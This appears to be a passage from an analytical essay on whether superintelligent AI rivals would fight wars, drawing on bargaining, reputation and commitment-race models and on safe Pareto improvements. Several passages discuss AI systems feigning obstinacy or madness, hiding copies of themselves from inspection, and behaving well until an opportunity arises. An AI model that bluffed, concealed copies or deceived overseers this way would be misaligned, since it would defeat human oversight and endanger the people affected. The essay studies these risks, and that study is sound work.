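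In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that ETH is false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof is an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in time roughly 2 raised to a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n). That exponent grows more slowly than n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. The strong version of ETH is therefore false too. Anthropic then released its own refutation, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

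No experiment or observation contributed to this. ETH was already false in 1999, and that followed from definitions every specialist knew, so an ideal Bayesian would have given it a probability of zero from the start. By that standard, Williams's 70% and everyone else's confidence were misperceptions, though the 70% was a sensible estimate by the more lenient standard. The same list gave only a 5% chance to the claim that randomness helps a computer with very little memory, and OpenAI's AI has since proved that it does not.

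The refutation ended the disagreement quickly because a proof is much easier to check than to find. OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding the proof takes longer. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, quotes Impagliazzo as calling the first version completely unreadable. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams helped to produce a clearer one before the release, and the group plans a fully human-readable proof and a meeting in 2027.

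A's chance of winning the war is harder to settle in this way, because nobody knows how to write a short proof that A wins in exactly 55% of the combinations. Computer scientists have known since 1990 how a machine that had counted all the combinations could convince a weaker machine of the total by answering a series of random questions, but the stronger machine would have to do the counting first.

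OpenAI's algorithm can in principle compute the war's outcome, since it counts solutions as well as finding them. The refutation of ETH settled what specialists had disagreed about, but in practice the algorithm would not help A and B at all. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to work out when the algorithm improves on trying every combination. The version that achieves the main result does so only for problems with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which would not fit in any computer's memory.

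### Do better reasoners disagree less?

When AI settles an old question, specialists often move on to a harder one. After the refutation of ETH, Gasarch proposed a weaker conjecture, that for some constant c between 0 and 1 no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps. Another of his favourite assumptions was about finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. Specialists had conjectured that no algorithm could do this in substantially fewer than n² steps, but Anthropic's AI found one that takes about n^1.9992. Gasarch suggested conjecturing a limit of n^1.5 until an AI beats that.

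Gasarch tells a similar story in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI showed how to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. He expected that either somebody would improve on this or people would slowly come to suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. It didn't occur to him that anyone would prove it, but OpenAI did within weeks. Two people who disagreed in October about whether 2.25 was optimal would have had no reason to disagree by the end of November.

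Hard questions are far from running out. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's release of 6 October solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those the AI received. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. He still believes that settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in the field, needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. A colleague who knows all the same theorems could reasonably disagree with him.

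Mathematicians look for questions that nobody can answer yet, so their disagreements would persist at any level of ability. Rival powers instead want to know who would win a war between them. If the model of that war stayed the same, faster computers and better methods would bring their estimates together. But as the rivals improved, each would have more weapons and plans to model, and the other side's plans would depend on calculations it makes during the war. To predict those calculations exactly, one side would in general have to run a copy of the other at least as fast as the original runs, while also doing its own work. If the two have similar computing power, each has to use shortcuts to model the other.

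More capable rivals would be better able to estimate how unreliable their shortcuts are. By testing its method on thousands of small wars it could solve exactly, a system could learn how far the method tends to miss and in which direction. It could then correct for a bias that appeared in the tests, but not for one that appears only in wars too large to solve.

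## An opponent who might be irrational

A superintelligence that had tested its methods on thousands of small wars would know how far to trust its own forecasts, but its rival might not know about those tests. Most of the models so far assume that both sides are rational and that this is common knowledge. If either side has even a slight doubt about the other's rationality, two perfectly rational sides can fight even though they agree about the odds, the costs and the stake.

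### A reputation for fighting

Economists first worked this out for price wars. The game theorist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Selten showed that a rational chain would always share, even though ruining the first few rivals seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain shares the market, and the last rival knows this and enters. What the chain does in the second-to-last town therefore cannot affect the last one, so it shares there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier town.

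Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain is a type that enjoys price wars. Suppose a rival gains 1/2 if the chain shares the market and loses 1/2 in a price war, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most 1/2. If the chain then fights, later rivals have seen an event whose probability was at most 1/2, so the probability they give to the type that enjoys price wars at least doubles. A probability that starts at one in a thousand can double only nine times without passing 100%. With a hundred towns, the first 91 rivals stay out. They are right to do so, because even a chain that hates price wars would fight them. If it gave in once, every later rival would know its type and enter.

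The result is the same if a single rival gets a hundred chances to enter, a situation closer to two powers with a series of disputes. The doubt also need not be about what the chain enjoys. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reached similar conclusions in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, where the chain always loses money by fighting. Its rivals suspect that they may have misunderstood the chain, and that it may follow a simple rule such as "always fight". As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the chance that the suspicion deters rivals does not shrink towards zero.

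When only one side has a reputation to protect, the result is mostly peace on that side's terms. Fighting becomes likely when each side doubts that the other is rational. Kreps and Wilson also considered a chain that suspects its rival of being a type that enters whatever happens. Even if both are rational, each then accepts losses in the hope that the other will give in first.

### What a one per cent doubt costs

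In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model two such sides negotiating over how to divide a prize of size 1. Each side may be an obstinate type that always demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and always rejects anything less. A rational side can pretend to be obstinate. When both sides can make offers frequently, the first to show that it is rational ends up accepting the other's demand, so the negotiation becomes a contest over who will wait longer.

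Suppose each side demands 0.6 of a prize, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and the prize loses value at a rate of 10% per period while they hold out. A side that concedes gets 0.4 of what is left, and its rival gets 0.6.

1. Waiting costs a side 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per period, because the 0.4 it could have now is losing value.
2. If the rival gives in, the waiting side gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. If the rival concedes at a rate of λ per period, waiting therefore brings in 0.2λ per period.
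3. If λ were higher than 0.2, nobody would concede, and if it were lower, everybody would concede at once. In equilibrium each side therefore concedes at a random moment, at a rate of exactly 0.2 per period.

The same steps give λ = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1) for any common demand a and rate of loss r. This agrees with Abreu and Gul's general formula, which also covers cases where the two sides differ in their demands and their patience.

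Only rational sides concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. The chance that a side has not conceded after t periods, given that its rival hasn't either, is e^(−0.2t). This falls to 1%, the share of obstinate types, when t = ln(100)/0.2, or about 23 periods.

| Periods elapsed | Chance that a side is still holding out | Chance that a side still holding out is obstinate |
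|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 7.4% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 55% |
| 23 | 1% | 100% |

Most contests end much sooner. The two sides together concede at a rate of 0.4 per period, so the average wait is about 2.5 periods. A rational side is indifferent between all the moments at which it might concede, including the first, so it can expect only the 0.4 it would get by conceding immediately. Together the two sides expect 0.8. A deal at the start would have given them 1, so the delay destroys a fifth of the prize. Both sides are obstinate in one contest in ten thousand, and those contests never end.

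Abreu and Gul write about delay in bargaining, but the same math applies to a war if the fighting shrinks the prize. Neither side misperceives anything, since each correctly gives the other a 1% chance of being obstinate. In Fearon's classification, the cause is private information, because each side knows whether it is obstinate but cannot convincingly reveal it.

Better reasoning would not remove this kind of doubt, because an obstinate type can reason well. It could be an excellent forecaster whose developers trained it never to give up a certain territory, or one that cares more about not yielding than about anything it could win. The third step of the argument about superintelligences concerns how a system draws conclusions from evidence, so it implies nothing about what the system will settle for.

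### When does the loss disappear?

The average loss of a fifth of the prize's value does not depend on the chance of obstinacy being 1%. If the chance were one in a million, each side would need 69 periods to build a full reputation for obstinacy, but both would still concede at the same rate and the average loss would be the same. If both sides were certain that neither could be obstinate, however, two equally patient bargainers who can make frequent offers would split the prize about evenly at once in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard model.

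Abreu and Gul show that this jump usually disappears when the two sides are not exactly alike. Suppose A demands 0.55 and B demands 0.6, with everything else as before. B now has to concede more slowly than A, because A loses less by waiting: conceding would give A only 0.4, but it would give B 0.45. B's reputation would therefore take longer to build, so B must sometimes give in at the very start. The rarer obstinate types are, the more often B does so: 40% of the time when the chance of obstinacy is 1%, 78% when it is one in a million, and 95% when it is one in a trillion.

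| Chance that each side is obstinate | Loss if both demand 0.6 | Loss if the demands are 0.55 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 9% |
| One in a million | 20% | 3% |
| One in a trillion | 20% | 0.7% |

So when the two sides are equally patient, making a more modest demand strengthens a side's position. If obstinate types could plausibly hold out for any share, a rational side can imitate one that insists on barely more than half, and a greedier rival will almost certainly give in when obstinacy is rare enough. Both sides therefore make nearly compatible demands, and the waste disappears. If one side is more patient, it gets more than half.

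The loss persists when the two sides are identical and no believable demand is just above one half. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, which Abreu and Gul discuss, rational sides all imitate the most modest type that demands more than half. If that type demands 0.6, they again lose a fifth of what they are dividing. Abreu and Gul treat exact symmetry as a special case that almost never arises. It could arise more easily between AI systems than between states, since two copies of one model have the same patience and would find the same demands believable.

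People behave roughly this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran the Abreu and Gul game in a laboratory with some obstinate types built in, and the human subjects imitated those types.

### Pretending to be mad

Richard Nixon hoped to end the Vietnam War by pretending to be the type of leader who would do anything. His chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, recalled Nixon saying that if the North Vietnamese thought he couldn't be restrained and had his hand on the nuclear button, Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days begging for peace. In October 1969 Nixon secretly ordered 18 nuclear-armed bombers to fly towards the Soviet Union to make the Soviets think he might be mad. The historian Jeffrey Kimball concluded that the strategy did not work for Nixon.

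*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo 2015) models when pretending to be irrational should work. In its simplest game, country A chooses between peace and attack. If A attacks, country B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A can agree to an armistice or escalate to total war.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks and B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
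| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Total war | 0 | 0 |

If everyone knows that A is rational, there is peace, because B would retaliate against an attack and A would then want an armistice. But suppose there is a 1% chance that A is a crazy type that always attacks and always escalates. If a rational A never attacked, B would assume any attacker was crazy and surrender, so a rational A would want to attack. In equilibrium, a rational A attacks about 10% of the time. An attacker is then rational with probability 10/11, so B is indifferent between surrendering, which gives a certain payoff of 1, and retaliating, which gives an average of 10/11 × 1.1 = 1. B retaliates 10/11 of the time, which makes a rational A indifferent between attack and peace.

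War therefore happens in about 10% of games, ten times as often as A is crazy, and more than 90% of these wars are between two rational countries. In general, as long as A is unlikely to be crazy, the chance of war is the chance that A is crazy divided by B's gain from retaliating against a bluffer instead of surrendering. That gain is 0.1 here. If it were 1, war would happen in only 1% of games. War is most likely when this gain is small. Unlike the loss in Abreu and Gul's symmetric case, the chance of war shrinks in proportion to the chance that A is crazy.

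A rational A gains nothing by pretending to be mad, since it expects a payoff of 2 whether or not it attacks, and B is worse off than if A were certainly sane. A would like to promise to bluff less often, because B would then take its attacks more seriously, but nobody would believe the promise. Acharya and Grillo find that pretending to be mad helps a leader only when others already think it fairly likely that the leader is mad and that the opponent is sane. If the opponent is likely to be mad too, a rational leader does not pretend.

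In the fuller version of the model, B may also be crazy and can make an offer after an attack. With the payoffs from Acharya and Grillo's example and a 0.5% chance that each country is crazy, A attacks in about 18% of games. B usually makes an offer that A accepts, so doubt about sanity mostly leads to extortion here. Fighting continues past B's offer in only about one in 460 games, and about 40% of those wars are between two rational countries. Acharya and Grillo put the share at about 75% in a similar case, but they count only the wars that follow B's lowest offer, leaving out those in which a crazy A rejects a middling one.

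### What the enemy knows that I know

A chain store may start price wars even if every rival knows for certain that it would rather avoid them, as Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson. Each rival may be unsure whether the others know, and so may expect the chain to fight for the sake of its reputation among them. Even if the chain knows that they all know, it can gain by fighting early, because this suggests to later rivals that it is not sure they know. Selten's backward induction requires common knowledge, so it can fail if there is a gap at any level of what the players know about each other's knowledge.

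A contest can do more harm when one side secretly learns that the other is rational than when neither side knows. Suppose, in the earlier example where each side demands 0.6, that A secretly steals a copy of B's program and learns that B is rational. B still concedes at a rate of 0.2 per period because it thinks that A might give in, but A knows that B will give in within 23 periods and simply waits. Since only one side is willing to concede, the average contest lasts longer, and the prize loses about 33% of its value instead of 20%. A gets about 0.404, hardly more than before, and B gets 0.27.

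If A announced and proved what it knew, B would concede immediately and A would get 0.6. So A would want to announce it, unless doing so would expose its source, provoke B or let B change its program.

Doubts about rationality also undermine the honest exchange of estimates that ends disagreement in Aumann's theorem. An online essay, *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, gives an example that can be adapted to war. A will win if a coin landed heads, and B if it landed tails. Each side has a private detector that is right 99% of the time. A's detector shows heads and B's shows tails, so each announces that it is 99% sure of victory.

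If each were certain that the other was rational, both would move to 50%, since the detectors are equally good and they conflict. But suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is a fanatic who always announces a 99% chance of its own victory. A rational B would have announced 99% only if one of the detectors had failed, which is rare, so A concludes that B is a fanatic with probability 92.6%. A's estimate of its own chance of winning therefore falls only from 99% to 95.4%. B reasons in the same way, so the two estimates add up to 1.91. Even if the initial suspicion were only 1%, each side would still give itself a 67% chance, and they would fight unless the war cost them together at least a third of the stake.

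This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, which assumes that the two estimates are common knowledge. A knows what B announced, but not whether a rational reasoner would conclude the same from B's evidence.

Further conversation could help. A fanatic would repeat 99%, whereas a rational B would now announce a lower number, which would show A that B was listening. Both could then move to 50%. But this works only if a fanatic cannot imitate this change and a rational B does not prefer to bluff.

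### Could superintelligences prove that they are rational?

People who expect superintelligences to avoid war often reply that machines can settle doubts about each other's rationality in a way that governments cannot. Two systems could read each other's code, or replace themselves with successors that both have checked. If it then became common knowledge that both were rational, neither could build a reputation for being irrational.

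The inspection would have to cover A's disposition rather than its abilities, because B would need to know that A would accept 0.4 if it became convinced that B would never move. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can answer such questions for every possible program. But if A wants to be trusted, it could design a bargaining program simple enough to come with a short proof of how it behaves. As with the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the proof may be very hard to find but easy to check, so A could find it and B could check it. The proof would not establish that this program controls A's weapons, or that A has no other copy elsewhere with different instructions.

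Observing the rival's conduct instead of its code has another weakness, which *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* illustrates with a test of extrasensory perception from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's work on probability. A woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. This practically rules out luck, but it does not distinguish a real gift from a faulty experiment. Someone who thought a fault 100,000 times as likely as a gift before the test still thinks so afterwards. Similarly, a perfect record of reasonable behaviour does not distinguish a reasonable system from one that is waiting for an opportunity to behave otherwise, since both would produce the same record.

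Inspection that reduces doubt without eliminating it may help greatly or not at all. If it cut the chance that the opponent is mad from 1% to one in a million, the risk of war in Acharya and Grillo's simple game would fall from 10% to 0.001%. In Abreu and Gul's symmetric contest, it would not reduce the losses.

Each side would also like the other to prove its rationality first. Suppose A proves that it is rational and B does not. Abreu and Gul show that A then gives in without delay, because B has good reason to keep pretending to be irrational. A gets 0.4, the same as it expected before, and B gets 0.6, so the whole saving goes to B. If both prove that they are rational, they can split the prize evenly.

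The two could agree to exchange proofs simultaneously, but either could refuse. If obstinate systems ignored requests for inspection and every rational system accepted them, any system that refused would be taken as certainly obstinate and would win 0.6, so rational systems would start refusing too. But obstinate systems should welcome inspection if a proof of obstinacy makes rivals give in at once. In that case only bluffers would refuse, and refusing would expose them. Inspection would then end the contest of waiting, but it would also reward any system that made itself obstinate on purpose.

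If the two sides build a successor together, neither has to give up control first, because both can check the successor before either hands over control. Each side then has to worry about whether its rival has handed over everything, instead of whether its rival is rational. That may be easier to resolve, since it is easier to count factories and missiles than to read a rival's dispositions, but a hidden copy of a program takes up so little space that it could be hard to find.

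Removing all doubt about each other's rationality could also make the rivals cooperate less. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If players who are certain of each other's rationality play a known number of rounds, backward induction leads them to betray each other in every one. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour can instead lead to cooperation, because a player may benefit from letting the other keep believing that they might be cooperative. Rivals with no known final round can also sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. But two superintelligences that expected to settle everything within a fixed number of rounds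 might be better off if each still thought the other could be a little irrational.

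## Two informed bargainers with incompatible demands

Two sides can fight pointlessly even when neither doubts the other's rationality. Suppose that A and B are rational and know everything about each other's strength and payoffs, including what each would lose in a fight, and that all of this is common knowledge. They are dividing a prize of size 1. Each demands either 0.4 or 0.6 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each side gets what it demanded. If both demand 0.6, they fight, and the fight destroys the prize.

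| | B demands 0.4 | B demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.4 | 0.4 each | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 |
| A demands 0.6 | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | nothing for either |

This is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A demand of 0.4 brings A 0.4 whatever B does. A demand of 0.6 is worth 0.6q, where q is the probability that B yields by asking for only 0.4. A should demand 0.6 whenever it puts q above 2/3. If A thinks q is 0.7, it expects 0.42 from the higher demand. If B thinks the same about A, both demand 0.6 and they fight, although they agree about the odds in a war and the damage it would do.

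A less destructive war makes this more likely. If fighting left each side with 0.3, as in Fearon's $100 example, A should demand 0.6 whenever q is above 1/3.

### Why rationality does not pick an equilibrium

The game has three equilibria. In one, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, and in the second, the shares are reversed. In the third, each side yields with probability 2/3, they fight one time in nine, and together they get 0.8 on average.

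Rationality alone doesn't guarantee that the two sides will reach any of these equilibria. In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out what follows if players know only the game, that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other player's strategy, which must itself be a best response to some belief, and so on without end. Both demands pass this test. A can demand 0.6 because it expects B to yield, and it can expect that because it thinks B expects A to demand 0.6, and so on. B can hold the same beliefs with the roles reversed. Repeated reasoning rules out no demands here, unlike in the dice game, where each round ruled out another number until nobody would bet.

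Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what else players would have to know to be in equilibrium. If each side is rational and knows what the other will do, they are in equilibrium by definition. For two players, a weaker condition is enough: both know the payoffs, that their opponent is rational, and what probabilities their opponent assigns to their own possible actions. Those probabilities then form an equilibrium. With three or more players, the proof also assumes a common prior and common knowledge of the probabilities.

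A and B do not meet this condition. If A knew that B expected it to yield with probability 0.7, A would know that B was about to demand 0.6, and could not keep believing that B would probably yield. They can hold these beliefs only because neither knows the other's. The theorem does not cover how they could learn each other's beliefs, and each has a reason to mislead the other, since a side that seems sure of winning is more likely to get its way.

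Even full knowledge of each other's beliefs would not guarantee peace. Suppose each side gives the other a 2/3 chance of yielding, and both know it. This satisfies Aumann and Brandenburger's condition. But yielding and asking for 0.6 are then equally good for each side, so both may still ask for 0.6. In their interpretation, neither side has to randomize in this equilibrium, because the probabilities describe only each side's uncertainty about the other.

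### A list of causes that includes miscoordination

Fearon's three causes of war do not cover this fight. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) give a longer list in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The list appears in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, where Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Agents count as rational if they maximise expected utility given their own beliefs, whatever those are.

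Some costly conflicts can happen in equilibrium, where each side knows the other's strategy, apart from private information, and responds to it as well as possible. Clifton lists four causes. Three are Fearon's, except that private information counts only if a side cannot or will not disclose it, and an indivisible stake counts only if the sides cannot draw lots for it. The fourth is that the sides are in a bad equilibrium although a better one exists. For example, two hunters may each chase a hare because each expects the other to, even though together they could have caught a stag.

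Other conflicts are incompatible with equilibrium, because at least one side is wrong or unsure about the other's strategy. Here the list has two causes:

- In miscoordination, each side's strategy could lead to a good outcome against some strategy of the other's, but the two strategies actually chosen clash.
- A side may fear that its rival punishes cooperative strategies more harshly than hostile ones, and so choose a strategy that cannot lead to a good outcome against anybody.

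Clifton believes that this list is exhaustive except for a few implausible edge cases, and argues for this informally. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that agents who can make conditional commitments and randomise together can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if the outcome is wasteful, the agents cannot commit or randomise in these ways, they lack information, they have settled on a bad equilibrium, or they are not in equilibrium at all. Clifton thinks that bad equilibria and fear of punishment are unlikely between rational agents, which leaves private information, commitment problems and miscoordination as the main causes.

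The argument begins with games in which both sides agree on what each outcome is worth, and then adds private information. This leaves out rivals who have the same information but different priors about who would win a war, unless a prior counts as private information, as Fey and Ramsay would prefer. It also leaves out rivals who have computed different odds from the same model.

Clifton also sets aside conflicts in which one agent loses nothing by fighting. A purely spiteful agent may gain from a war that ruins its rival. An agent that would rather punish forever than accept less than its favourite settlement behaves like the obstinate types in Abreu and Gul's model.

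### Better commitment can make it worse

Clifton thinks that mutual inspection and joint successors might solve the information and commitment problems between advanced AI systems, though perhaps not early on, when systems may be able to start a war before they can design a transparent successor. These methods do not solve miscoordination, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example much like the game above. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has. If neither could bind itself, they could still back down.

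Perfect inspection does not remove the problem either. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. Their example is about scheduling a meeting, but it also applies to A and B. Suppose A thinks B will probably submit a program that yields to any rival whose code always demands 0.6, and demands 0.6 from everyone else. This would be a sensible choice for B, since it takes advantage of flexible rivals and avoids fights with stubborn ones. A's best response is a program that always demands 0.6. If B reasons the same way about A, both submit programs that always demand 0.6, and they fight even though each program has the other's complete code.

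A side that could commit first, and prove it, would avoid this problem. In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, if the other driver sees it in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that systems which care only about the consequences of their choices will therefore want to commit as soon as possible. Such a system gives in to any credible commitment it learns about, however unfair, because resisting would leave it worse off. How much each side has learned about the other when it commits is what matters, rather than the clock time.

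Suppose that A and B will split the prize evenly if neither commits, and that a side which finds its rival already committed to 0.6 accepts 0.4. Let r be the probability that B has already committed without A knowing. If A commits to 0.6 now, it gets 0.6 with probability 1 − r, and otherwise there is a fight, which is worth 0 to A. If A waits, it gets 0.4 with probability r and 0.5 otherwise. Committing is better for A than waiting whenever r is below 1/5. So if each side thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other has already committed, both commit and they fight.

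One objection is that any system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that others may commit while a system is still thinking, so systems may commit while they are less wise than they will later become. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, though by 2020 Kokotajlo's post described it as one of the most important things to think about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

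### Two ideas of a fair share

Two sides can make incompatible demands even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard definitions of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of land, and B could use all of it but A could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50 units, the division with the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 units and B about 67, two-thirds of what each could use.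 If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they claim about 117 units between them.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this problem on simple learning systems that had full information about each other's rewards. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first option gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2. The first has the larger total, and the second is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a fair coin between them gives the largest product of the players' average gains, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

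Agents trained separately did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair when they shared an idea of fairness, and much worse when they didn't. Separately trained agents cooperated easily in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. In a more complicated game, some agents mistook a rival's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several ideas of fairness and switch when the rival seems to be following another one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no idea of fairness. But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one always ends up accepting the inflexible one's terms. A designer who knows this has a reason to build an inflexible agent, and two such designers face the same problem as A and B. These agents were far simpler than a superintelligence, but the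 conflict between being flexible and avoiding exploitation does not depend on how well an agent reasons.

### Is a wrong guess a misperception?

Political scientists often define misperception broadly. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) includes "misjudgments about how others will react to one's policies". In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) counts misjudging an adversary's intentions among the forms most relevant to war. By these standards, A misperceives B whenever A expects B to yield and B does not.

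The narrower definition used here depends on whether A's evidence supported its guess, and sometimes it clearly did not. If A and B are copies of one model with the same evidence, and A knows this, A should expect B to reach the same conclusion it does. A copy that thinks "the other will probably yield, so I will demand 0.6" has ignored its best evidence about the other's choice, much as Alice ignored her evidence when she bet on a 4.

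In other cases, the guess is sound. Suppose that each side decides by a long chain of reasoning that the other cannot follow. In 17 typical encounters, only A demands 0.6 in seven, only B does in another seven, and both do in the remaining three. A side about to demand 0.6 is right to give the other a 70% chance of yielding, and a side about to yield is right to expect the other to demand 0.6. Both sides are calibrated and neither could do better by changing its demand, but three encounters in 17 end in a fight.

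Rivals that have never met may have no such record. Their evidence may not distinguish a 65% chance of yielding from a 70% chance, yet a side will ask for 0.4 if it believes the chance is 65% and 0.6 if it believes it is 70%.

The answer affects the sixth step of the argument about superintelligences. On Jervis's definition, they can fight through misperception, because a superintelligence can guess wrongly what an equally capable rival will do. On the narrower definition, a sound guess that turns out wrong is not a misperception, but the step is still mistaken because it includes only Fearon's three causes. A and B could fight even if none of the three applied. They have no secrets about their strength or resolve, they may be able to bind themselves to anything, and the prize is easy to divide.

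Counting each side's plan as private information would stretch the term to cover almost every war, since rivals rarely know each other's plans in advance. Disclosing a plan would also work differently from disclosing a fact about one's situation. If B reveals that war would do it little harm, A learns something that was already true, whereas if A proves that it will demand 0.6, B yields because A committed first.

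### Making the clash less costly

If A and B could agree on an even split before making their demands, both would accept it, because each expects only 0.42 from demanding 0.6. But if each were 90% sure the other would yield, each would expect 0.54 and refuse. Their expectations would add up to 1.08, so no fixed deal could satisfy both. This resembles mutual optimism, except that the two sides are too optimistic about the bargaining instead of the war.

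Safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in a 2022 paper, are meant for such cases. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the two sides would otherwise have played, so they can adopt it without agreeing on who would have won. Powell's lottery, which has the same odds as a war but destroys nothing, is an example.

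DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé apply the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program first computes what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow the original instructions. A player never loses by adding this renegotiation step if it believes that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

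The players still have to agree on which improvement to adopt, and each would like the clash resolved in its own favour. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, each can be sure of at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. For A and B that is 0.4 each, which is much better than a fight. But if the two could demand any share at all, the efficient outcomes would include one in which A gets nothing, and the guarantee would be worthless. The guarantee can also encourage clashes, because a side that is sure a clash will end with 0.4 each loses nothing by demanding 0.6. Both may then demand 0.6 every time and waste a fifth of the prize.

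Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this side effect by preserving every incentive. Their players make the same choices as before, but only on paper, and commit to converting the result into better real payoffs with the same structure. The conversion may only shift or scale each side's payoffs evenly. This allows no improvement in the game between A and B. No outcome is better for both than a 0.6–0.4 split in either direction, so the payoffs from those two splits must stay the same. If two different payoffs for a side stay the same, shifting or scaling evenly cannot change the rest.

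A and B can still gain by bringing in an outsider:

1. Each writes down 0.4 or 0.6, and they promise not to fight whatever the result.
2. Each receives exactly what the original game would have given it. If both wrote 0.6, they get nothing and the outsider takes the whole prize. If both wrote 0.4, the outsider gets the remaining 0.2.
3. The outsider pays for this right in advance, and A and B split the payment equally.

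If the outsider thinks that each side will write 0.4 with probability 2/3, the right is worth 4/9 × 0.2 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.2. A and B then each get 0.1 on top of what they get from the game. This payment is the same whatever they write, so it gives them no reason to demand more.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a sale can help in almost any game where the players' total payoff is not fixed. They assume that the outsider cannot influence the players, who make no other commitments before the sale and learn nothing from the price. The scheme also needs an outsider able to collect. Two superintelligences fighting over most of the world's resources might not find one, and each would need to trust the other to hand over the prize.

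Each of these schemes helps only if both sides adopt it in time. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test AI models for this.

### Focal points and what AI systems demand

People often coordinate without any special mechanism by choosing whatever option stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When two sides are in identical positions, the obvious focal point is an even split. Two strangers who could each demand any share of $100 would probably both ask for $50. The focal point is less obvious when the sides differ, as in the land example, where dividing the land evenly would not satisfy both sides equally.

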